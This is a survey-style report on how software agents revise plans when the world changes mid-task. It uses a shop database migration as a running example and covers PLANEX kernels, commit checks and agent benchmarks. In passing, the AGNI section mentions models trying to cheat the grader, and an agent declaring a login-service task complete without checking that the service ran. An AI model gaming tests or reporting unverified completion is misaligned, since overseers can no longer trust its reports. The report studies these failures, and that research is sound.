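# Safe plan revision when the world changes midway through a long agent task

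## What it means to revise a plan partway through a task

Plan revision means changing a plan after carrying out part of it. A traveller revises a plan when the airline cancels the second of two flights, and a builder does so after finding water under a half-laid floor. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions, have worked on the problem since the early 1970s. It has become a practical problem because people now let software agents carry out long tasks in live systems while other people and programs are working in them.

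### Agents, plans and a running example

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Many current agents run on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), such an agent reasons about the task, calls a tool (for example, to run a database command or send an email), observes the result, and updates its record of where things stand. It repeats these steps until it completes the task or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, stresses that the agent needs "ground truth" at each step, meaning the actual result of the command, and that it can pause at checkpoints to ask a person. The guide also warns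 that errors can compound when an agent works alone for many turns.

People often give agents mundane tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) lists rebooking a disrupted train connection and matching invoices against purchase orders before posting them. Such work should be judged by the state the agent leaves behind and whether its report of that state is true, not by how convincing its final message is.

An agent acts on observations of an earlier moment, because time passes between observing and acting. In *Gaia2* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents, the clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an event can happen while the agent is still reasoning about the previous one.

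A plan is a set of intended actions, some of which depend on the results of others. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to work as intended, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, draws a plan as a graph with an arrow u → v, called a dependency, wherever the preconditions of action v rely on the effects of action u. If u goes wrong, the agent has to recheck v and every action reachable from v along the arrows.

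Suppose an agent must move a shop's order records from an old database to a new one, and its plan has eight steps.

| Step | What must hold first | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | The agent can read it | A file now holds every order up to that moment |
| 2. Create the new database | The shop has an account with the new provider | An empty database exists |
| 3. Copy the records | The new database exists and the old one is readable | The new database holds the old orders |
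| 4. Check the counts | The copy has finished | The agent knows whether the totals match |
| 5. Point the shop at the new database | The totals match | Orders from the shop's website go to the new database |
| 6. Email customers | Their orders are visible in the new system | Customers have a message saying so |
| 7. Delete the old database | Nothing uses it, and every order exists elsewhere | The old records are gone |
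| 8. Close the old account | The account holds nothing the shop needs | The shop loses access to the old provider |

Steps one and two do not depend on each other. Step seven depends directly on step one, and it depends on steps two, three and four through step five.

After step five, the agent checks the old database again and finds orders newer than its copy. A colleague's program is still adding orders from an online marketplace. The backup is therefore out of date, and the new database lacks the late orders too, so the email in step six would be false for some customers. No tool has returned an error, though, and the delete command in step seven would still run. Tewari's model treats an action as broken when the agent can no longer execute it. Step seven is a worse case because the agent can still execute it, even though it should not.

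### Three sources of trouble

A plan can stop fitting because the world changed, because the agent was wrong from the start, or because the user changed the goal. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, write a planning problem as P = ⟨I, G⟩, where I is the initial state and G the goals. Later the agent faces a different problem, P′ = ⟨I′, G′⟩. If the world has changed, I′ differs from the state the plan predicted for that point. If the agent was wrong from the start, I′ also differs from the prediction, but only because the agent's description of I was false. If the user has changed the goal, G′ differs from G.

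Each source has its own line of experiments. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) studied a changed world in *EnvOS*, where agents booked clinic appointments through a portal. The portal showed the agent where a session would take place, then moved the session on a later request without announcing it. The move had to come after the agent read the page. If it had come earlier, nothing the agent had seen would have become outdated, and a wrong booking would have needed another explanation.

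In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that a model could already complete, found an assumption behind a successful run (for instance, that a certain directory accepts new files), and broke that assumption before a new run began. They kept the instruction and the test for success the same. Nothing changed during the run, so the agent was in the position of someone who starts with a mistaken belief.

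Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied changes of goal in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They interrupted web-browsing agents partway through a task with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request, or withdrew a detail. The shop's owner might write "move the customer reviews too", "use the other provider", or "skip the email". The agent does not have to discover such a change, because the user tells it. But the message does not undo steps the agent has already taken, so "skip the email" does not help if the email already went out in step six.

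From here on, this report deals with changes in the world, which an agent often cannot distinguish from a mistake in its initial beliefs because both show up as an observation that contradicts a belief. Logicians have a separate theory for each case. Belief revision concerns which earlier beliefs to discard when new information contradicts them, while belief update concerns what must have happened in the world to produce the new information. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, illustrate update with an office database that records table 7 in office 1 and then receives the fact that table 7 is in office 2. Under update, the conclusion is that somebody moved the table, whereas under revision it would be that the record had been wrong.

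Neither theory works as a general rule. Friedman and Halpern show that update always explains an observation by recent changes, which is a strong assumption. The logician Craig Boutilier objected to update with the example, quoted in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016), of a chemical test that should turn red in acid. If the test does not turn red, pure update requires the observer to suppose that, if the liquid was acidic, something extraordinary happened, when the natural conclusion is that the liquid was never acidic. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) treats the harder case in which the observation comes after a series of the agent's own actions. The agent may then have to correct what it believed before the first action and work forward again from there.

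The shop's agent is in that position after step five. The late orders could equally have come from a program that the colleague switched on ten minutes ago or from one that has been running for years, which the agent missed because it assumed that only the website wrote to the database. The difference affects how much work the agent has to redo. If the program started after step four, the copy and the count were sound when the agent made them, and only the later orders are missing. If it was running all along, it was also writing during the copy and may have edited orders that the agent had already copied, which a count of records would not reveal. The agent may be able to tell which happened by checking the times on the records.

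The agent may also have caused the problem itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for returning an agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint. It notes that agents sometimes delete critical files or contaminate a database, and that every later step then runs in the degraded environment. An agent without a good record of its own actions could easily blame the colleague for its own mistake.

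### Repair, replanning and abandonment

Once it knows that the plan no longer fits, the agent can repair it, replan, or abandon the task.

Repair means changing the damaged part of a plan and keeping the rest. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) presents a planner that regenerates the affected steps and leaves the steps before and after them unchanged. In the shop, the agent could keep all eight steps and insert a few before step six. It would have the colleague redirect the marketplace program to the new database, copy across the orders that arrived late, compare the records again and make a fresh backup. The redirection must come first, or the second copy will go stale like the first.

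Replanning means making a new plan from the present state without trying to keep the old one. For example, the agent might find signs of several more programs that nobody listed and give up the idea of a single switch. Its new plan might keep the two databases in sync and retire the old one only after nothing has written to it for a month. Running the original plan again from step one would be a rerun, not replanning, and it would do harm here. Customers have been ordering through the new database since step five, and emptying it to make a clean copy would erase their orders.

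Abandonment means giving up the goal, or handing it back to a person, before the task is complete. Tewari groups escalating to a human with giving up because in both cases the agent stops pursuing the goal by its own plan. The shop's agent would report what it has done and what it found, and then stop. Stopping does not restore the original situation. Two databases are now in use, each with orders that the other lacks, and a warehouse worker who checks only one will miss parcels.

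Researchers use the word "replanning" differently. Talamadupula and colleagues use it for any response that produces a new plan. They distinguish a restart, which the old plan doesn't constrain, from replanning that stays close to the old plan (a property planners call plan stability) or that respects what other agents have come to rely on. Tewari uses "replanning" only for starting over. This narrower usage is better when the question is whether to repair the old plan or start over.

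### Finishing the task and doing no further damage

Up to step five, the actions that would finish the task would also keep the orders safe, but this is no longer true. The agent could finish the task as stated in three more steps, ending with the old database deleted and the old account closed, but step seven would now destroy the only copy of the late marketplace orders. To avoid further damage, the agent has to hold back steps seven and eight, leaving the task unfinished for now. It may also have to do something that isn't in the plan, such as contacting the colleague.

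Doing nothing also causes harm, because while the program runs, more orders land in a database that the shop no longer reads. Pointing the shop back at the old database would hide the orders that customers have placed since step five. So the agent has to compare how each choice, including waiting, would affect the orders, and consider what it could undo afterwards. It can reverse the redirection with some work and send a correction after a false email, but it cannot recover a deleted order that has no copy.

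How the agent should revise its plan depends largely on what the owner asked for. The owner wanted every order in one reliable place, and *Delete the old database* was a step towards that. An agent that treats the step as the goal will delete the database whatever it contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that plans go stale on long tasks and describes a task contract fixed at the outset. The contract records the outcome, the non-goals, the evidence required, the limits and the agent's authority, so that the test for success stays the same while the plan changes. The shop's contract might state that every order must survive the move and that the agent may not interfere with other people's programs. The first clause rules out step seven for now, and a check for late orders at the moment of deletion (a commit check) would enforce it. Under the second clause, the agent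 may copy the late orders but must ask before switching off the colleague's program, because that is outside its mandate (what the people it works for have authorised it to do).

Three bodies of work bear on choices like these. Automated planning offers precise concepts and the longest record of attempts. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, a program that carried out a robot's plans and executed only the part still necessary for the task. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) then extended both PLANEX1 and STRIPS, the program that made the plans. STRIPS assumed that nothing changed except through the planned actions, but a single colleague with a marketplace program can make that assumption false. Clinical practice addresses the question of permission. Clinicians follow protocols that other people wrote and approved, but patients change in ways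 their protocols don't cover, so medicine has had to settle who may depart from a protocol and how they must account for it. Experiments with agents show what current systems do when nobody tells them that something has changed. In the clinic-booking test of Kadu and colleagues, the model Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the final screen showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when the screen included a reminder to re-check the source, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the new location. In a different test, on insurance claims, the same model re-checked the policy unprompted and got all ten claims right. These are small samples from one synthetic workplace, but the clinic result suggests that the main difficulty in that task was noticing the change, more than responding to it.

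## When a change in the world breaks a plan

An agent in a live system sees changes all the time, and most of them don't affect its task. Invalidation is a change that makes at least one of the plan's remaining actions impossible, useless or unsafe. Because only remaining actions count, a change that breaks a plan at one step may be harmless at another.

### Which changes count

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely when a change invalidates a single pending action. The safety condition P(u, s) holds for action u in state s when the action's ordinary precondition is true, current policy allows the action, the data are intact, and the action's effect is not already in place. A change invalidates the action if P is false afterwards. If P is still true, the change is harmless, even if it altered the record the agent had read.

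A change in the world invalidates a plan if at least one remaining action would have an unmet condition when the agent reached it, assuming the agent had carried out every earlier action as planned.

Suppose that after step five, when the agent has pointed the shop at the new database, an administrator adds an audit column to the old orders table to record who last edited each order. Comparing the old database's structure with yesterday's would reveal the change, but it doesn't affect the remaining steps unless the shop needs the audit history. Those steps require that customers' orders are visible in the new system, that the old database is idle and every order is held elsewhere, and that the old account contains nothing the shop needs. The late marketplace orders make the condition for deletion false and the email to customers partly untrue, even though they look like a smaller change,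 a few more rows in a table that gains rows every day.

These changes could have had the opposite effects earlier in the task. A marketplace order that arrived before step three would have done no harm, because the copy would have included it. An audit column added then might have stopped the copy, if the copying tool rejected tables with mismatched columns.

The same goes for facts that an agent remembers. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably post routine printed documents to it without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address has the same age, source and recorded confidence in both cases, so only the action differs. A check is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does.

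### How PLANEX monitored a plan

Execution monitoring means comparing the state of the world with what the plan needs while carrying the plan out. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had to work out how to do this for Shakey, a robot cart that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that the results of actions rarely matched the planner's predictions exactly. An exact match was unnecessary, since most features of a situation don't affect the rest of a plan, but the monitor had to identify the few that do.

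The solution in PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, was the kernel: the set of statements that must be true at a given point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes computed kernels backwards from the goal. For a plan of n actions, the final kernel Kₙ₊₁ contains the statements that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel is then

Kᵢ = (statements that prove the preconditions of action i) ∪ (statements in Kᵢ₊₁ that action i does not add).

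In the shop, K₇ includes the conditions that the old database is idle and that every order exists elsewhere, because step seven needs both. Step eight needs an account that holds nothing of value. If the account holds only the database, deleting the database in step seven makes that condition true, so the condition isn't in K₇. The audit column doesn't appear in any kernel.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how PLANEX used the kernels. Before each action, it checked them backward from the goal until it found one that was true. If that was the goal kernel, the task was complete. Otherwise it carried out the action that followed the kernel. If no kernel was true, it called the planner. The robot could therefore skip a step whose result already existed, or repeat one that had failed, without making a new plan.

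Fikes described how he expected a run to go in which Shakey has to push three boxes together using a map with three errors. The first box is not where the map shows it and is already next to the second, an unlisted box is in the way, and a door marked open is shut. The robot bumps into the unlisted box, adds it to the map and tries again. It then finds nothing where the first box should be, takes a picture and corrects the map. With the map corrected, a later kernel is true, so PLANEX skips the first push. At the shut door no kernel is true, and the planner finds a route for the third box through two other doors. After the detour, the kernel before the last action is true, and the robot finishes with the final push of its original plan.

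In the 1972 version, Fikes and colleagues also replaced the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables. If the robot found a door locked, PLANEX might then be able to reuse the same steps to go round through another room.

The same search goes wrong in the shop. Once the late orders arrive, every kernel from K₄ onwards is false, because each needs something that only a complete copy could provide. K₃ is still true because the new database exists, the old one is readable, and the later steps are supposed to supply everything else. PLANEX would therefore go back to step three and copy the records again. This could erase the orders that customers have placed since step five, a risk PLANEX would miss because a kernel lists only what an action needs to succeed, not what repeating it might destroy.

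Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that the monitor took its sensor readings as given and did not gather more data when it could not determine whether a statement was true. Under the STRIPS assumption that only planned actions change the world, a statement that PLANEX found true would stay true until the robot acted. In a system that other people and programs are using, the statement may become false before the agent acts.

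### The gap between checking and acting

In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, a program reads the state and decides that an action is safe, but the state changes before the program acts. Language model agents are especially vulnerable because they can base a decision on a page they read many steps earlier.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a damaging example from ordinary automation in October 2025. Other programs found the DynamoDB database service through records that translated its name into network addresses. One component kept producing new plans for those records, and three independent copies of another, the Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one already in place.

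One Enactor passed that check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan in the main regional record with its old one. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was by then the active plan, and this removed every address for the service. The automation could not recover, so engineers had to fix the problem by hand. DynamoDB itself was disrupted for nearly three hours, and the effects on other services lasted into the following afternoon.

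The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran, so checking more carefully at the start would not have helped. A commit check avoids this problem by testing at the moment the action takes effect. In a database this can be a single conditional command, such as "mark this record as approved if its version is still 17". The database carries out the test and the write as one operation, so no other program can change the record in between.

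### What a commit check should compare

A commit check can still be too blunt. Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to compare three kinds:

- The any-change check blocks the action if a counter covering the whole system has moved.
- The version check blocks it if the version number of the record that the agent read has gone up.
- The condition check tests the safety condition itself again.

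The researchers used sixteen infrastructure operations, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting an approved role. Another program made a change between the agent's read and its write, and the researchers paired each harmful change with a harmless one. They then replayed the same proposed action under every check, so that any difference in the outcome came from the check.

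One of the operations promotes a snapshot, which makes a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent sees that a snapshot is at version 17 and has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the agent to promote it. The safety condition requires all of these facts to be true and the data to be intact.

| Change before the write | Any-change check | Version check | Condition check |
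|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now failed, version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit counter updated, version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Monitoring note written elsewhere, version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the failed validation invalidates the promotion. The version check also blocks the promotion after the audit update, because either change raises the version number to 18 and the number doesn't indicate what changed. For the same reason, the check would treat the shop's audit column and its late orders alike if each raised the old database's version.

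The main trials ran scripted actions on a real PostgreSQL database, with 3,520 trials for each type of protection. Of these, 1,600 included a harmful change and 1,600 included a harmless one.

| Protection | Unsafe writes (all attempts) | Harmless changes wrongly blocked | Safe completions (all attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
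| Any-change check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

(Safe completions can exceed 54.5% because the scoring also credits a valid final state that the other program produced.)

An unsafe-write rate of 45.5% means that every harmful change got through. The separate check did no better than having none because the researchers tested the worst case, placing each change in the gap between check and write. In a second set of trials, changes arrived at random while the agent paused to think. Writing without any check was unsafe on 66.0% of attempts in one busy setting, while the separate check never let through more than 0.2%. Reading again just before acting removes most of the danger when the gap lasts less than a millisecond, but a delay can lengthen the gap without warning, as in the DynamoDB failure.

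The figures for harmless changes also depend on the mix of changes, which the researchers chose. With random timing and sixteen other programs writing, the version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. A shop database gets far more routine edits than dangerous ones, so an agent subject to a version check there might spend much of its time needlessly blocked.

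When the version check used the version number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. For example, if the record is at version 17 but the model writes 18 by mistake, and a harmful change then raises the record to 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead. Nearly all of these unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. When the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of reading, there were no unsafe writes on the same proposals.

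The models' confidence could not replace a check. Zheng and colleagues measured how well it separated safe proposals from unsafe ones on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.57. The stated confidence fell in the highest of ten bands for 87% of proposals. A model cannot lower its confidence in response to a change it has not seen.

The message that follows a block affects how often models try the unsafe action again. When it gave only a new version number and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried after 48.2% of blocks. Supplying the true current state reduced this to 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message also reported that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the exact clause.

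The four models behind the leak and retry figures were small, with about three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers ran them in compressed form with extended reasoning switched off. Stronger models may well copy version numbers correctly and retry less often. The confidence result is more likely to hold for them, because the change is hidden from any model and two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, also scored near chance. The rates in the main table came from scripted actions, so they don't depend on a model.

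### Remembered facts that have gone out of date

A database record can have a version number, but much of what an agent relies on comes from conversations and notes, which usually don't have one, so the agent itself has to notice when a later remark has made an earlier fact untrue.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios buried in long conversation histories. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop recommending the bike. The paper calls this a propagated conflict, because a change in one fact undermines another. In a simpler kind of conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

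Each scenario came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, another assumed it did, and a third asked for help, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either fact. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it recognised that the old one was outdated in 92% of direct questions but rejected the false assumption in only 30% of the questions that made it. For propagated conflicts, the figures were 69% and 14%. On the question that mentioned neither fact, it scored 71% when both remarks concerned the same fact and 55% for propagated conflicts.

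The large drop when a question takes the old fact for granted matters for long tasks because instructions are full of assumptions. The shop's owner might write, "now that every order is in the new system, delete the old database". An agent that would answer correctly if asked whether any orders were missing from the new system could still accept the owner's assumption and delete those orders along with the old database.

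Better retrieval alone does not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a memory system that stores past conversations and retrieves relevant pieces. When a question assumed the old fact still held, LightMem retrieved the newer remark 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The researchers' own prototype decides which older entries are invalid when new information arrives, instead of waiting for a question. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at using the new fact unprompted. On the latter, it scored only 32% for changes to the same fact and 43% for propagated changes.

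The scores are for models from early 2026 and earlier, and they come from personal conversations, where a wrong answer leads to a bad suggestion but doesn't delete anything. They also may not apply equally to other models, since *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) finds that reliance on outdated evidence varies with model size. But the same kind of failure also occurs in real work. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions in which people used coding agents. They kept 40 candidate cases in which the agent continued to use old information despite evidence that it no longer applied. In each case, a failed task, a correction from the user or an unsafe modification followed. The count is rough because a model selected the candidates before the researchers checked them.

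### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition check in ShiftGuard scored perfectly only on the conditions that the researchers wrote into it. When they removed the policy clause, 8.0% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The rate was 6.4% without the ordinary precondition and 4.0% without the test for an effect already in place. Removing the data integrity clause made no difference, because another clause happened to catch the same cases.

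They also tried five hazards that the complete conditions did not mention:

- A new job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants a role.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another program starts replacing the same credential.
- The pool of available workers runs out before the agent expands a job.

The condition check missed all five changes in every trial. The cruder any-change and version checks caught three of them (the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the competing replacement) because those changes altered the record the agent was about to write. For a deletion, it may be worth running a version check alongside the condition check and investigating every unexplained change, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve, while a miss means losing the data.

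No check caught the new job or the exhausted pool, because the relevant facts were in tables that neither the version number nor the system-wide counter covered. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix the deletion check by also requiring that no job use the file. This worked if the job had finished registering its use before the deletion began. If the two overlapped, the unsafe deletion went through in all 100 trials, because the database could test the condition against data from before the job registered. The fix prevented this only when both programs had to obtain the same lock first. In the shop, the colleague's marketplace program would have to use the same lock as the agent.

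Peng and colleagues' system can find some of the missing conditions by changing or removing one stored record at a time and having the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the agent was relying on that record, and the system verifies the record before going ahead. On 150 coding tasks with corrupted records, this and the repairs that followed raised correct outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3%. But the method can only test facts that are already in the stored records. Suppose the shop's old database also holds customers' gift-card balances, which nobody mentioned when the owner described the task. A commit check that every order exists elsewhere would pass, and the deletion would wipe out the balances.

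## How well language-model agents notice, diagnose and adapt

When a commit check leaves out something important, such as the gift-card balances, the shop relies on the agent to notice the problem and work out what to do. "Adapting" is a loose name for this, because it runs together four steps, and an agent can fail at any of them:

1. The agent meets evidence of the change. When it lists the latest orders in the old database, some are newer than its copy.
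2. It recognises that the evidence is unexpected. Nothing should have added orders there after step five.
3. It diagnoses which assumption failed. The website was not the only program writing to the old database.
4. It revises its strategy. It has the colleague redirect the marketplace program, then copies the late orders.

Singh and colleagues label their experimental runs with nearly the same steps. They count a diagnosis only if the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to guide a response, so repeating an error message doesn't count. A wrong diagnosis can waste the first two steps. If the shop's agent decides its first copy missed some rows, it will run the copy again, and the marketplace program will soon add more rows.

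### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated pipeline that breaks the assumptions behind successful runs. A grader script tests the result of each attempt.

The pipeline first has GPT-5.5 attempt a command-line task eight times and keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. The same model then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them that the instruction doesn't guarantee. These concern what the agent will find, which commands it can use, what it may do, and how the system will respond. AGNI picks an assumption, designs a change that makes it false, and writes both the changed environment and a new reference solution.

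AGNI keeps a change only if the new reference solution passes and the old one fails, which shows that the task is still solvable and that the old approach no longer works. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least once in eight fresh attempts. A model then reads those attempts, and AGNI discards the change if GPT-5.5 passed without adapting or tried to cheat the grader in any of them.

In one task, the agent must count the errors and warnings in log files. AGNI stored the same logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but still concluded that the logs contained none of the search terms. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

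AGNI shows what agents do once a false assumption blocks their progress. Because it makes every change before the run starts, it cannot show whether agents would re-check facts they had already confirmed.

### How much the agents lose

The researchers ran seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each version. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

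| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
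| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The changes lowered every model's success rate on every collection. On average, the models lost 37% of their original successes on Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2. A model's success on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how much it would lose. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored about 12 points below both after the changes.

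GPT-5.5's scores are hard to compare with those of other models because AGNI's pipeline relied on GPT-5.5. The pipeline kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve, which helps its scores, but also targeted assumptions taken from GPT-5.5's own runs, which hurts them. The changes mattered to the other models too, since their runs touched the altered part of the system at least 90% of the time.

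To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, the researchers also stated it in the instruction, without advice on how to respond. They measured the share of the loss that this recovered:

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (success on the original task − success when not told).

On Endless Terminals the average was 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore disappears when the agent knows about the change in advance. The remaining 28% or so reflects the difficulty of completing the changed task even with that knowledge. But an agent told about the change can skip all of the first three steps, so we can't tell from these results which of them caused the loss.

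People also do worse when the world no longer matches what they have been told about it. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models directions through a small simulated village. Some of the directions were out of date because of changes such as a blocked road. People succeeded 96% of the time with correct directions, 78% with outdated ones and 44% with none. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, the figures were 85%, 65% and 30%. Only five people took part, so the human figures are rough, but the large gap between outdated directions and none suggests that a partly outdated plan can still be much better than no plan.

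### Where agents get stuck

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on the changed Endless Terminals tasks and mark which steps each agent reached. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 reached a diagnosis in 78.5% of runs and a working revision in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Most of the difference arose at diagnosis, when the agent had to work out what the surprising evidence meant.

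Without a diagnosis, an agent often tries the same thing again. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20 retried again on the next step 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 9% of the time. Agents sometimes revise their strategy successfully without a diagnosis, but they complete the task less often when they do. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the runs in which it diagnosed the problem before revising its strategy and 20% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because simpler problems are easier to diagnose and to solve.

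The comparison between the two models is uneven because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode. Reasoning effort alone can make a large difference. Moving from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6's success, though, peaked at 74.7% with medium effort and fell to 70.8% with high. Grok-4.20 might well diagnose more changes with reasoning switched on, so the results are better evidence of where agents fail than of which company's model is better.

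Whether an agent sees the evidence also depends partly on what it chooses to check. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service and package it as a file that the grader would launch. AGNI had added a system setting that let the build succeed but made the service crash on startup. In one run, the agent launched the service, read the error, fixed the cause and passed every test. In another, it confirmed that the file existed and declared the task complete, so the error appeared only during grading. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it trusted the matching counts from step four and never looked at the old database again.

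### When the change happens during the run

Other tests do change the world while the agent is working. They differ in how easily the agent can find out.

In *Gaia2*, the agent works in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps, and the software shows it important notifications before its next step. In one scenario, the user is going to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The friend's reply arrives partway through the task. Because the user has anticipated the change and a notification reports it, the main difficulty is responding correctly. On scenarios of this type, the best models tested, both from 2025, scored only 42.1% (Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning) and 40.4% (GPT-5 at high effort). They scored 62.1% and 69.2% on long sequences of actions without such changes.

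An agent can also work out the right response too late. On the scenarios with deadlines, GPT-5 at high effort scored 0% because its reasoning time counted against the deadline. When the researchers stopped counting that time, it scored 34.4%. The higher reasoning effort that helped GPT-5.4-mini in AGNI could therefore make an agent miss deadlines in a live system.

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which an event upsets the plan midway and the agent usually has to discover it through its tools. In one task, the agent must send insulin to a clinic. After the van has left, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, and the delivery deadline moves from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. The agent can learn this by looking up the hours again, and must then cancel the first delivery and send a faster van by a direct route. In 30 of the tasks, the event makes the goal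 impossible, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |

The events caused at least part of the difficulty. When the researchers removed them and adjusted the success tests to match, all four models they compared did better, and the models' ranking changed. Even with eight attempts per task, only one of which had to succeed, the best model solved fewer than half the tasks. Repeated attempts would be of little use in the shop anyway, because the agent can delete the old database only once.

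Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring faults. Some agents kept acting on the old state, for instance by repeatedly requesting the same blocked route. Others noticed the failure but misread its cause, for instance by mistaking a regulatory restriction for a technical error. Others adapted but stopped without checking the result, for instance by reallocating supplies without confirming that they covered the demand.

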